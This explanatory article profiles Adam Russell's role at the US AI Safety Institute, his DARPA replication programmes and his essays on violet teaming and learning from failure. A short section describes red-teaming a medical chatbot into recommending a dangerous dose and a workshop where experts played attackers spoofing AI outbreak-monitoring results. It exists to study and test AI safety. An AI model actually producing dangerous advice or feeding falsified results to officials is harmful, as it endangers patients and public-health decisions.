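# Adam Russell as Chief Vision Officer of the US AI Safety Institute

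## Russell's appointment and the job of chief vision officer

Adam Russell is an American anthropologist who has spent much of his career managing research programmes for the US government. On 16 April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, named him chief vision officer of the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a new body created to test advanced AI models and write guidance on their risks. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards.

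Raimondo filled four other posts on the same day. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety. Mara Campbell moved from another Commerce agency to become acting chief operating officer and chief of staff. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, became senior adviser, and Mark Latonero came from the White House to run international engagement. Russell and the four others joined Elizabeth Kelly, the director, and Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, whom Raimondo had chosen in February. The Department of Commerce's release, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, has a paragraph on each of the five new appointees. The date comes from NIST's shorter copy.

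### An institute without legal powers

The Biden administration announced the institute on 1 November 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). President Biden had signed an executive order on AI earlier that week, and Raimondo and Vice President Kamala Harris were in Britain for the first international AI Safety Summit. Russell, then a research director at the University of Southern California (USC), sat on a panel at the summit and discussed it afterwards in USC Today's *AI Safety Summit*. The Department of Commerce (2023) said the new institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could test for emerging risks. Its main focus was the most advanced models.

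*The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (CSIS, 2024) is the transcript of a public conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which Kelly gave a reason for putting all this in a standards agency. Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, remarked that the US government usually keeps fundamental research and safety testing in separate agencies. Kelly replied that with AI the two had to happen together. Even developers did not know why their models produced some outputs, or which safeguards worked best, so good tests needed new research, and good guidance needed both research and testing. NIST had its own scientists and had worked this way before, when Tabassi led the project to develop its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

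Reich (2025) pointed out in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk to AI safety researchers, that Congress had never authorised or funded the institute. The CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip manufacturing, had paid for a sizeable team at Commerce, but the AI Safety Institute relied on what Reich called "couch change" from the department's existing budget. Its staff was always very small, and Reich thought he was about its fifth hire.

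The institute also could not order a company to do anything. The Department of Commerce described its part in the executive order as a mix of reporting requirements and voluntary measures, and the institute worked on the voluntary side. Kelly told CSIS that the institute was not a regulatory organisation. Reich had already made the same point in the month of the appointments, in Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024). The institute's staff could test a model before its public release only if the developer gave them access. This arrangement was based on commitments that the White House had negotiated with the leading companies in 2023.

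Reich thought that agreeing to government tests was plainly in the companies' interest. They knew better than anyone how fast their models were improving and how people might misuse them. A government test allowed them to say that they were not the only ones checking their models, and it might help them with liability if something went badly wrong. To his knowledge, no company had withdrawn by March 2025. But he worried at the time that, because the companies gained from being seen to cooperate, the public could mistake a government test for government approval. The tests covered a narrow set of dangers, chiefly biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, and did not show whether a model was safe in ordinary use.

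An organisation in this position has to persuade companies to open their models, outside researchers to contribute, and both to adopt guidance they are free to ignore. That may be why such a small body had a senior post for vision, though the release announcing the post gives no reason for it.

### The duties on paper

Commerce defined the job in one sentence, saying Russell would "shape and help implement the vision and strategy" of the institute and communicate that vision externally. His NIST staff page, *Adam Russell* (2024), has the same wording and lists no other duties.

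The other leaders had more concrete duties. Kelly was to provide executive leadership, management and oversight, and to coordinate with AI work elsewhere in the government, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Tabassi was to lead the main technical programmes and shape research, guidance and model evaluations. Christiano was to design and run tests of frontier models, the most capable of the day, focusing on abilities relevant to national security. The trade publication MeriTalk judged his post the most technical of the five April posts.

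On these descriptions, if a developer offered the institute an unreleased model, Christiano would design and run a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Tabassi's programmes would supply the research behind the test and turn the lessons into guidance for the rest of the field. Kelly would be responsible for the whole operation and bring in other agencies with relevant expertise. Russell's part came earlier and was more general. His remit covered what the institute was for, which problems it should take up, and how to explain those choices to outsiders, but it did not put him in charge of testing models.

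The institute's leaders had overlapping responsibilities despite their distinct titles. Tabassi's and Christiano's jobs both included evaluations, and Reich later recalled Christiano as chief technology officer, the title Raimondo had given Tabassi. Several people also shared the outward-facing work. Reich dealt with civil society organisations, Latonero dealt with foreign governments, and Kelly publicly explained the institute's strategy at CSIS in July 2024.

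The institute published that strategy, its strategic vision, on 21 May 2024, five weeks after Russell's appointment. *Adam Russell*, the biography on the website of his home institution, the USC Information Sciences Institute, describes him as "responsible for developing" it. This is a stronger claim than the government's "shape and help implement", but it comes from his employer and not from NIST, and people usually help write their own staff biographies. The two descriptions are compatible, since the government's sets out the job in advance and the biography looks back on it.

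### On loan from USC

Russell stayed at USC when he took the post. He had directed the AI Division of its Information Sciences Institute, which had more than 170 faculty, research staff and graduate students, since 10 July 2023, according to Cohen (2023), in *Adam Russell to Lead USC Information Sciences Institute’s Artificial Intelligence Division*. In its April 2024 release, the Commerce Department referred to him in the present tense as the division's director, but announced that Reich would be on leave from Stanford. Russell continued to direct the division after his time at the AI Safety Institute, until early 2026.

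An IPA assignment made this possible. This is a temporary loan of an employee to a federal agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Universities, state and local governments and some non-profit organisations can make these loans. The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006). An assignment can last up to two years, and the parties can extend it by up to two more. They must sign a written agreement before the assignment begins. Either organisation can end the loan at any time, but should give 30 days' notice and its reasons if possible. The loan ends automatically if the home employer stops employing the person.

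The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, describes the practical terms of these assignments in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The work may be full-time, part-time or intermittent. The host agency and the home institution negotiate how to split the cost, and the host agency may pay all, some or none of it. The agreement should guarantee the employee's old job, or a comparable one, when the assignment ends.

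The institute had no budget of its own, so borrowing staff had an obvious appeal. Reich, whom Stanford lent full-time, joked that one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. It is unclear from Russell's NIST and USC biographies whether USC paid his salary in the same way, or how many days a week he worked for the institute.

Because Russell was on loan, he could lead the drafting of a strategy, assign work and set milestones, but he could not rate the performance of the federal employees who worked on it, discipline them or reward them. Federal conflict-of-interest laws also barred him from taking part in matters in which USC, his home institution, had a financial interest. This restriction was relevant to USC's Information Sciences Institute, whose head, Craig Knoblock, told Cohen that much of its research money came from federal funding agencies of the kind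 Russell had worked for.

### How long he served

The April 2024 start date for Russell's assignment is fairly certain. It fits the wording of the release, in which all five appointees "will join" the leadership, and Reich started that month too. NIST created Russell's staff page on 2 March 2024, six weeks before the announcement, but this does not show that he had already begun work.

Russell is usually said to have left the post in January 2025, but no firm source confirms this. USC's biography gives no dates for the post. NIST still listed Russell as chief vision officer when it updated his page on 27 June 2025. By NIST's account, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that same month, so the page is not a reliable guide to who was working there. An undated notice for an online talk, Tethics & Chill's *Inside the Guardrails*, describes both Russell and Reich as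 former officials "fresh from their roles". Reich's last day was 17 January 2025, just before the change of administration.

Russell may have left at the same time, but the change of president does not show that he did, because Reich also reported in March 2025 that the great majority of the people hired under Biden were still at the institute. Agencies have to keep a copy of each IPA agreement, which records the period it covers, so the Commerce Department may have a firm date on file. Without that record, the evidence supports only "April 2024 to about January 2025", which would be about nine months, well within the two-year limit.

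### The career behind the appointment

Russell came to the institute as a social scientist with long experience of government research funding. In outline:

- Doctorate in social anthropology, University of Oxford, after a first degree in cultural anthropology at Duke
- 2009: programme manager at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community
- 2015: programme manager at DARPA, its much older counterpart in the Defense Department
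- 2020: chief scientist of the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, University of Maryland
- 2022: acting deputy director of ARPA-H, a new agency for health research
- 2023: director of the AI Division, USC Information Sciences Institute
- 2024: chief vision officer, US AI Safety Institute
- 2026: head of the X-Labs initiative at the National Science Foundation (NSF)

Russell held three of these jobs on loan from universities. Maryland lent him to the government for ARPA-H, and he later returned there to help run a research centre, according to IMSearch's notice of his USC appointment. USC lent him to Commerce and then to the NSF. Interviewed in *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026), Russell accepted the suggestion that he was addicted to setting up new institutions, and recalled that someone had once called him an "ARPA-holic". He listed his work on the AI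 Safety Institute, which by then had its third name, alongside IARPA, DARPA and ARPA-H.

ARPA stands for Advanced Research Projects Agency. Agencies of this type fund research that has a fair chance of failing but would matter a great deal if it worked. Most have few or no laboratories of their own. They hire programme managers for a limited term, and each manager picks a problem, designs a time-limited programme around it, chooses teams from universities and companies to do the work, and can stop paying a team that isn't making progress. At a conventional funder such as the NSF, researchers mostly propose their own projects, other researchers review the proposals, and the winners then have several years to do the work. According to *NSF experiments with new kind of science funding*, ARPA managers have often been more hands-on and flexible than that system allows. Russell used a DARPA saying,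 "Take us from disbelief to doubt," to describe the standard of proof for an early result.

Russell mostly picked problems about people. At IARPA he ran one programme on strengthening human reasoning and problem-solving and another on detecting whether someone is trustworthy. At Maryland he helped launch INFER, a platform that pooled many people's forecasts to estimate risks, which has since moved to the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. Cohen quotes Emilio Ferrara, a USC computer scientist who had worked with him, as saying that Russell was not the typical machine learning person "who has one hammer".

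Russell's DARPA programmes come closest to what the AI Safety Institute would later need, because they dealt with how reliable scientific results are. Two of them, SCORE and Ground Truth, tested the methods of social science.

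## The DARPA programmes SCORE and Ground Truth

Both programmes addressed a practical problem for the US military. A guest on the radio programme Science Friday said that DARPA used a lot of social and behavioural research and wanted to know how far to trust any one finding. In the early 2010s, Brian Nosek, who runs the non-profit Center for Open Science, and his colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original result only 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026).

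Russell's DARPA biography mentions an interest in "big validation" of the basic measures in social science. In a 2017 interview for the agency's series *Voices from DARPA*, which Hoffman (2017) summarised, he argued that the traditional difficulties of social research had limited its value for national security. He thought new experimental designs and tools might produce results reliable and predictive enough for officials to act on. One of his examples was how modern environments affect people's social identities and the choices they make because of those identities.

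Ground Truth, which DARPA had announced earlier that year, tested social scientists' methods on simulated societies. SCORE, a much larger programme that began in 2019, tested their published findings.

### How SCORE worked

SCORE stands for Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence. The New York Times credits Russell with the idea, a kind of credit score for science. An official could check whether a finding was solid enough to support a policy or, in Russell's words, "might make for a book in the airport". Repeating every study would cost far too much, so DARPA wanted software to do the scoring. Social Science Space's *Higher Education Reform* (2019) quotes the call for proposals, which asked for scores with explanations that were at least as reliable as the best human expert methods.

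The Center for Open Science sampled 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology to marketing, and then extracted claims from them. BITSS's *Chapter 2 Scoping*, a guide to checking published research, quotes SCORE's definition of a claim as "a single major finding from a published study", together with the methods and results that support it. If the abstract did not quite match what the authors had tested, the results took priority.

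Two groups then forecast whether about 3,000 of these claims would replicate, or hold up when tested with new data. The repliCATS project, led by Fiona Fidler at the University of Melbourne, had experts discuss each claim in groups and combined their estimates mathematically. Replication Markets, led by Charles Twardy, used surveys and a betting market. An asset that paid $1 if a claim replicated and traded at 60 cents implied a 60% chance of replication. *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) told prospective traders that a separate team would pick about 200 claims at random for testing.

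Three more teams built automated forecasters. Pennsylvania State University's was a prediction market in which all the traders were bots. TwoSix Technologies and USC, Russell's later employer, built the others. In an interview summarised in Valdosta State University's *DARPA Officer Talks Social and Behavioral Science Reliability Initiative*, Russell said he expected such tools to use signals from inside a paper, such as sample size and whether the authors had shared their data, and from outside it, such as the reputation of the authors and their institutions.

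Finally, hundreds of researchers tested some of the claims. Before each replication, the team asked the original researchers for their materials where possible, sent its design to independent reviewers and publicly registered its plan. It then collected new data or found existing data that the original study had not used. Designing a replication still required judgement. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2009 study that showed Americans material about President Obama. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, depending on what it thought the original claim was about.

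### Following one claim and scoring a forecast

SCORE also included some newer research on the COVID-19 pandemic. One claim, from a 2020 paper by Pennycook and colleagues, was that asking people to think about the accuracy of a single headline made them better at telling true COVID-19 headlines from false ones when deciding which to share.

Suppose that a group of forecasters had given this claim a 70% chance of replicating. (The figure is invented.) One way to grade them is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0:

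- If the claim replicates, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Lower scores are better, and they are only informative as an average over many claims. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is the benchmark for knowing nothing. Overconfidence raises the average score. If 70% of a set of claims replicate, a forecaster who says 70% for each will average 0.21, while one who says 90% for each will average 0.25, the same as one who always says 50%.

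Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden tested the headline claim in two stages in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*. They did not find the effect in the first stage, which had 701 participants, but found a small one after adding a second round of participants. A forecaster's grade on this claim would therefore have depended on when the team stopped collecting data.

### How many findings held up

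SCORE checked published findings in three ways. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives the main results.

| Check | What the researchers did | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Repeated the original analysis on the same data | 143 | 54% matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Robustness | Had at least five independent analysts study the same data in their own way | 100 | 74% of analyses reached the original conclusion, 34% found nearly the same effect size |
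| Replication | Tested the same claim on new data | 164 | 49% succeeded |

The reproduction figures probably make research in the field look more reproducible than it is, because data was available for only 24% of the 600 papers the team started with. Of the papers whose authors had shared both data and code, 77% reproduced precisely, compared with only 11% of those for which the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

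Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. Their main criterion for success was a statistically significant result (p < 0.05) with the same pattern as the original. By this standard, 49.3% of papers replicated, after adjusting for papers with several claims, and 55.1% of individual claims did. For most of the other papers, the replication found no significant effect, but for about one in ten it found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

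The effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which fell from about 6% to 1%. Small samples are a poor explanation, because a typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Some decline was to be expected, because the researchers tested only positive findings, and studies that happen to overestimate an effect are more likely to produce them. They also did only the replications that were feasible, completing them for 164 of 1,500 eligible papers, so the 49% may not hold for the rest.

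The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues got rates from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 measures. The highest came from pooling the new data with the original data, which favours the claim because the original result was positive. Some of the lowest came from measures that required the old and new effects to be about the same size, which count a replication as a failure even if it finds a much larger effect. An official who only needs to know whether a policy has some effect could reasonably use the significance test, but one who is comparing its benefits with its costs needs the size to be right and has more reason to worry about these results.

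### How well people and machines predicted the results

The human forecasters did fairly well. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared both projects' forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Replication Markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly and repliCATS 68%. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, either project would rate the one that replicated higher about 76% of the time. The Center for Open Science's announcement gives higher accuracy figures, 76% and 78%, because it uses the best-performing metric for each project. The sample of 37 is small, but The New York Times reported that experts were right about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications.

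The software fell far short of what DARPA had asked for. Rajtmajer and colleagues found in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (2026) that the three systems could partly imitate the spread of human judgements but could not tell claims that replicated from claims that did not. Nosek did not know why, but he pointed out in the Association for Psychological Science's *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust* that SCORE began in 2019, when AI was very different.

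Newer systems have done better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public competition to predict replications, and the first two rounds tested predictions against SCORE's results. None of the 10 teams in the first round beat a Brier score of 0.25, but all 15 teams in the second round did with their best models. In the second round, 78% of the claims that the models rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth. The third round used 41 claims about health behaviour, and only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* partly attributes the decline to overconfidence, since claims with the highest scores replicated much less often than the models predicted. A tool with this record could help decide which studies to repeat first, but an official could not safely use its score in place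 of a replication.

Language models can also do some of the checking. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), models reanalysed data from SCORE studies and reached the original conclusion in 80% of cases, but recovered the effect size in only 24%. Human analysts in the robustness study had similar trouble agreeing on effect sizes.

Even with better forecasts, a credit score would have a more basic problem, because it puts everything into one number. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) compared the three kinds of check and found correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between them, though at least one of these is probably distorted by how the team chose papers. A finding that passes one check may well fail another. SCORE did make its data openly available, and a well-documented shortfall like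 this is close to what Russell later called intelligible failure.

### Ground Truth: societies with known rules

A study and its replication can share the same flaw, so even a successful replication does not show that researchers have explained a finding correctly. In a real society, they cannot look up the true causes to check their explanation. Ground Truth, which C4ISRNET's *DARPA seeks more accurate social science* covered in April 2017, had researchers study artificial societies instead. Russell said in Space War's *Putting social science modeling through its paces* that if DARPA created these worlds, it would understand all the causes in them and could see which methods found those causes.

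Four teams built simulations of urban life, financial governance, disaster response and geopolitical conflict. In each, simulated people made decisions and interacted under rules that only the builders and evaluators knew. Teams led by the University of Chicago and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory studied all four simulations. They could request data much as they would in the real world, for example by asking for interviews or experiments. Every request went through an evaluation team, which kept the builders and researchers from learning each other's identities or passing on hints.

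The programme had three rounds, each with three tests. Researchers first had to explain a society by diagramming its variables, with arrows from causes to effects. They then had to predict what would happen, including under conditions that had not occurred, and finally prescribe actions to bring about a desired result.

The evaluators graded the diagrams on precision (the share of a team's answers that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct answers that the team found). If a simulation had 50 variables and a team named 10, of which 9 were real, its precision would be 0.9 and its recall 0.18. The actual teams showed a similar pattern, with precision on variables between 0.5 and 1 and recall between 0.06 and 0.62. They did much worse on the arrows, which represented causal links. At best, 43% of the links they proposed were real, and they never found more than 27% of the links in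 a simulation.

Depending on the simulation and round, between 4% and 75% of the teams' predictions fell within an acceptable range, as did between 25% and 100% of their prescriptions. The teams said they made their predictions largely without using the causal diagrams they had just drawn, so a good prediction was not evidence that they understood the society.

The researchers blamed a shortage of data. To keep the exercise realistic, the organisers had at first limited how many simulated people a team could survey. They relaxed the limits in the second round and gave teams full datasets for the prediction and prescription tests in the third. The evaluators found no clear sign that more data helped, but with so few teams and simulations, they could easily have missed a benefit.

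A method that works on a simulation may not work on real people, as the organisers largely accepted. They had not tried to reproduce real societies, which they presumed were far more complex, and they left the question for later work. They proposed comparing simulations with the real systems they resembled, then running the same research methods on both. Poor results arguably carry over to real societies better than good ones, because a method that cannot identify causes in a simple world with plentiful data seems unlikely to do so in a complicated one. But social scientists know a lot about real people before they begin, and that knowledge may have been little help in an invented world.

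### What Russell did and what others finished

Russell managed both programmes. According to The New York Times, SCORE was his idea. It is less clear who first thought of Ground Truth, though he presented it to the public at its launch and later helped write the organisers' overview of it.

Russell left DARPA in 2020, when SCORE was about a year old. The repliCATS project collected forecasts until 2022, and that December the Center for Open Science's *Confidence at Scale* (2022) described its DARPA work as nearing its end. A grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, then paid for further development of automated scoring (Center for Open Science, 2023). The main results came out in April 2026, three of them as papers in *Nature*. By then 865 researchers had worked on SCORE, and most of the testing and analysis had happened without Russell in charge.

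## Russell's published views on AI risk and on learning from failure

In the second half of 2023, less than a year before joining the AI Safety Institute, Russell published two pieces about risk. The first, written with the biotechnology specialist Alexander Titus, was about making AI systems safer. The second, which he wrote alone, was about how research agencies could learn more from projects that fail.

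### Red, blue, purple and violet teaming

Titus and Russell (2023), in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should practise "violet teaming". They credited the idea to the technologist Aviv Ovadya, who had written about it earlier that year. The name extends a set of colour terms from cybersecurity. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines:

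- A red team attacks the system as an enemy might. Here it would try to get the chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose.
- A blue team builds defences, such as a filter that blocks wrong doses.
- A purple team does both jobs together, so that each attack leads to a better defence.
- A violet team does all this and also looks at the people around the system. It would ask whether patients might stop calling their doctors, whether nurses would check the answers, and whether the chatbot would leave patients better off.

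Titus and Russell thought the first three were fairly intuitive, because they amount to testing whether a thing does what it should. But many risks only appear when people start using a system. Users find uses and misuses that its developers did not foresee, and the system changes how people deal with one another. Testing the model alone can't find all of these risks, so developers also have to study what people do "with, through, and because of" AI. Depending on the system, that could mean studying how a laboratory organises its work or how a whole population behaves. This work never ends, because developers keep retraining their models and people keep adapting to them.

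The two authors believed that AI could do catastrophic harm without enough precaution, and that undue regulation of AI in the life sciences would probably hurt the economy and national security. They considered audits and review boards indispensable, but wanted developers to address safety and public benefit while designing a system instead of leaving them to outside reviewers at the end.

Their main example was biotechnology. AI models that design proteins or DNA sequences can speed up the search for new medicines, but they could also make it easier to engineer dangerous organisms. Titus and Russell suggested that the model itself screen for hazards as it generates a design, rather than having the design checked afterward, and that it be able to explain its decisions. Developers would then measure whether the model was still good at legitimate protein engineering and had become less useful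 for causing harm. Titus had already written about violet teaming in biotechnology, so this part of the paper may owe more to him than to Russell.

The example doesn't illustrate the central argument very well, because a screening step inside a model is a technical defence that a blue team might build. A violet team would also need to know who had access to the model and what scientists would do when it refused a legitimate request. Two of the paper's other examples, a DARPA programme on protecting AI from deception and models that resist retraining for harmful purposes, are just as technical.

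The paper is also much stronger on principles than on procedure. Titus and Russell suggested that the US health department could bring together experts in AI and biotechnology to model risks and stress-test systems. They did not explain in any detail who else should take part, what the team should do first, or how it should weigh a benefit to one group against a risk to another.

### A first trial in 2026

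Three years later, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Texas A&M University and elsewhere developed a procedure for violet teaming and tried it in a workshop. They knew of no earlier attempt to put the idea into practice (Batalis, Connors et al., *Violet Teaming in Practice*, 2026). Titus advised them on the design.

The workshop was about using AI to watch for outbreaks by monitoring people and the environment for any disease-causing organism, instead of looking only for those on a fixed list. The organisers divided the experts into groups of four or five. They tried to give each group at least one person who knew the field, one who knew the technology, one with experience of government policy or programmes, and one who worked on security. Each group invented an AI capability and followed it through three sessions, with about an hour of discussion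 in each:

1. As advisers to the Defense Department, they chose the capabilities that would most improve outbreak monitoring.
2. As well-resourced attackers, they considered whether those capabilities would help them do harm.
3. As government officials, they planned how to introduce the capabilities, deal with the misuse they had just identified, and get past practical obstacles.

In the second session, the groups found that the capabilities they had invented would make an attacker's plan slower and more complicated, and were not much use for designing a worse pathogen. Policy discussions at the time often focused on the danger that AI tools for biology would help someone design one. The groups thought an attacker was more likely to interfere with the monitoring system. False alarms could distract officials from a real attack or destroy their confidence in the system.

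Some of the best solutions were not technical. One group worried that an intruder could make the system display a false laboratory result. No cybersecurity measure could rule this out, so the group proposed that officials telephone the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. In another case, a group revised a promising proposal after policy experts pointed out that the agency in the scenario had no legal authority to carry it out.

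The telephone call illustrates Titus and Russell's argument well, since someone testing only the model would have had no reason to think of it. But the workshop is weak evidence that violet teaming works better than other methods. It was an exploratory exercise about imaginary technology, and the organisers did not try to measure performance or risk. No comparison group did ordinary red teaming on the same scenario, so the same mix of experts might have done equally well in another format. The finding about pathogens also applies only to the capabilities these groups discussed, and other AI tools for biology could be much more useful to an attacker.

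Batalis and colleagues did not recommend violet teaming as a replacement for red teaming or other safety tests. They thought it would suit technologies that people are likely to want whatever the risks, when there is enough to assess but still time to change the design. They also advised future organisers to spend more time on background, because discussions sometimes wandered when participants did not know each other's subjects.

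### Starting ARPA-H

Russell's ideas about failure came out of an earlier job. In May 2022 the US health secretary chose him to get ARPA-H running until it had a permanent director. He described the experience in "How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure", an essay in the Fall 2023 issue of *Issues in Science and Technology*, where he called himself the agency's "very temporary, de facto leader". He had an uncertain budget and a small staff with little experience of ARPAs. Legislators disagreed about what the agency was for, and at first he could not hire programme managers.

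After 11 years at ARPAs, Russell was surprised at how little anyone knew about why they succeed. Former directors and scholars offered plenty of advice, but much of it was contradictory. They said an ARPA should be agile but build continuity, and that it should drop many ideas early without dropping the good ones. In the spirit of his earlier work on forecasting, he decided to treat each opinion as a prediction that a particular action by an agency would lead to a particular result.

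### How to fail intelligibly

Russell's term for a failure that an agency can learn from is "intelligible failure". He asked agencies to take three steps.

ARPAs should first distinguish a technical failure from a mistake. If a team carries out a sensible but risky plan and the technology does not work, that is a technical failure, and an ARPA should expect it. An agency with no technical failures may be making the mistake of choosing projects that are too safe. Agencies should then collect data, including programme managers' forecasts of success and reviews of what went right and wrong, and use it to test the advice about what makes an ARPA work.

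Suppose managers forecast a 20% chance of success for each of 20 programmes. (The numbers are invented, but Russell reported an unofficial consensus that 5% to 30% of programmes should succeed.) If about four succeed, the managers are judging risk well. If 15 succeed, the programmes were much safer than the managers claimed, and the agency may be avoiding hard problems. Without the forecasts, those 15 successes would look like an excellent record.

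Russell expected unwillingness to learn from failure to be a bigger obstacle than the lack of a method. An ARPA has few career officials to defend it, and critics can use a record of its failures against it, so it is safer for the agency not to know. But an agency that keeps no record cannot explain how its failures contribute to its mission, and its staff will gradually choose safer projects.

He then made six predictions about what an ARPA needs and suggested ways to test them. He expected some to be wrong. He coined a word for each prediction, such as "endurgency" for a lasting sense of urgency.

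1. A strong origin story helps an ARPA by reminding staff what could happen if they take no risks. DARPA's is the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and IARPA's is the attacks of 11 September 2001. An agency could survey its staff to find out whether they agree on what their own "Sputnik moment" is, and then check whether agreement predicts impact.
2. An ARPA does better if it decides which programmes to start and stop by a fixed set of questions. DARPA's are the Heilmeier Catechism, named after a 1970s director, and include "What are you trying to do?" and "Who cares?" Russell had seen people decide by instinct and use the questions afterwards to justify it. His test was whether an agency could show both successes and failures that came from the same principled process, and whether this predicted major achievements.
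3. An ARPA has to manage people's egos, incentives and rivalries as carefully as its technology, or staff will be too afraid to risk failure. It could ask all of them, including support staff, whether they feel free to try things that might not work, and see whether the answers predict impact.
4. An ARPA loses impact if it protects its reputation by picking problems that already have fairly simple solutions. It could find out whether it was doing this by estimating the risk of every project and tracking how many failed.
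5. Powerful supporters do damage when they try to control what the agency funds or whom it hires. Researchers could measure how free an ARPA is to make unpopular decisions, or record whether its supporters defend its useful failures or only advertise its successes.
6. An ARPA should recruit "aliens", by which Russell meant people who move between fields out of curiosity and dissatisfaction with their own. He drew on work by the sociologist James Evans and others on how breakthroughs often occur when scientists enter unfamiliar territory. Experts are easier to identify and to justify hiring, but they may assume that they already know what they need to know.

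Most of these tests depend on knowing how much impact an ARPA has had, and Russell admitted that nobody is sure how to measure it. There are also very few ARPAs to compare, and they differ in age, budget and subject. Tracking forecasts against failure rates is by far the most practical proposal, because a single agency could do it with its own programmes and would learn something even without a measure of impact.

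### Replies to the essay

*Issues in Science and Technology* published several replies in its next issue under the title "Embracing Intelligible Failure" (2024). All were broadly favourable, but they raised problems that Russell had not addressed.

A former DARPA official who had spent 15 years at the Gates Foundation agreed that "aliens" were good at finding new ideas, but thought they were seldom suited to developing them and bringing them into wide use. The president of the consultancy Science Advisors, who had helped propose ARPA-H, saw no need to study whether powerful supporters cause trouble, because disease advocacy groups and many universities had refused to back the agency unless the legislation favoured their interests. The same writer pointed out that DARPA has the military as a built-in customer, while a successful ARPA-H project may never reach the market.

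A co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a science policy think tank, doubted that politicians would tolerate frequent failure outside defence, where secrecy gives an agency some protection. Federal funders still cited Solyndra, a solar panel company that collapsed after receiving a government loan, as a reason for caution. The co-founder suggested an award for programme managers whose worthwhile bets had failed. The head of the Good Science Project, which works on research funding, wanted agencies to be clearer about whether a project might fail because the team is incompetent, the science is impossible for now, or nobody wants the result. In this view, an ARPA should take large risks only on the science.

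The most serious objection came from a Stanford physician and the head of Blueprint Biosecurity. They agreed with Russell about technical failure, but said an agency should prevent accidents and misuse rather than wait to learn from them. One of their examples was Agent Orange, the herbicide the US used in Vietnam despite warnings about its health effects.

This is an important limit on learning from failure. A good record of a failed research programme may justify the money and time spent on it. But a harmful technology that works as designed counts as a technical success, and the people it hurts get nothing from the lesson. Violet teaming is partly an attempt to find such harms before they happen, so the essay works better alongside Russell's piece on violet teaming than alone. He had also dealt with the problem in practice. According to the Institute for Progress's co-founder, Russell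 added questions about misuse, and about how a technology would spread, to ARPA-H's version of the Heilmeier Catechism.

### NSF X-Labs

Russell now leads X-Labs at the National Science Foundation (NSF), where he can try out some of his ideas about funding. NSF announced the initiative in May 2026, with up to $1.5 billion over ten years for independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. The first two topics were scientific instruments and quantum systems. In September NSF invited proposals on AI for physical systems and previewed two more topics for later in the year.

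NSF's X-Labs initiative funds teams in stages, according to R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* (2026). In Phase 0, which was due to begin in December, each team gets up to $1.5 million over nine months to organise itself and plan. NSF then decides which teams continue to Phase 1, worth $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years, and can later select the best for a second phase of the same size. The money comes through contracts instead of ordinary grants. Jennifer Woods, who helps university researchers find funding, says in Heterodox STEM's *The Institute for Progress and Science* (2026) that a university may lead a team at first, but by Phase 1 the lab must be an independent organisation with its own full-time staff.

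In a December 2026 interview with Ruiz, Russell said he had long wondered why funders bet on projects when they could bet on teams. He also connected X-Labs with AI, arguing that nobody knows what superintelligence will bring and that living things respond to that kind of uncertainty by trying many approaches. In his view, an organisation that optimises for one goal has to know exactly what it wants and may prove fragile if the world changes, so he wanted NSF to have several ways of funding research before it knew which ones it would need. He doubted that anyone starting NSF today would design it as the government did in 1950, and thought new technology might take over some of the coordination that institutions now provide.

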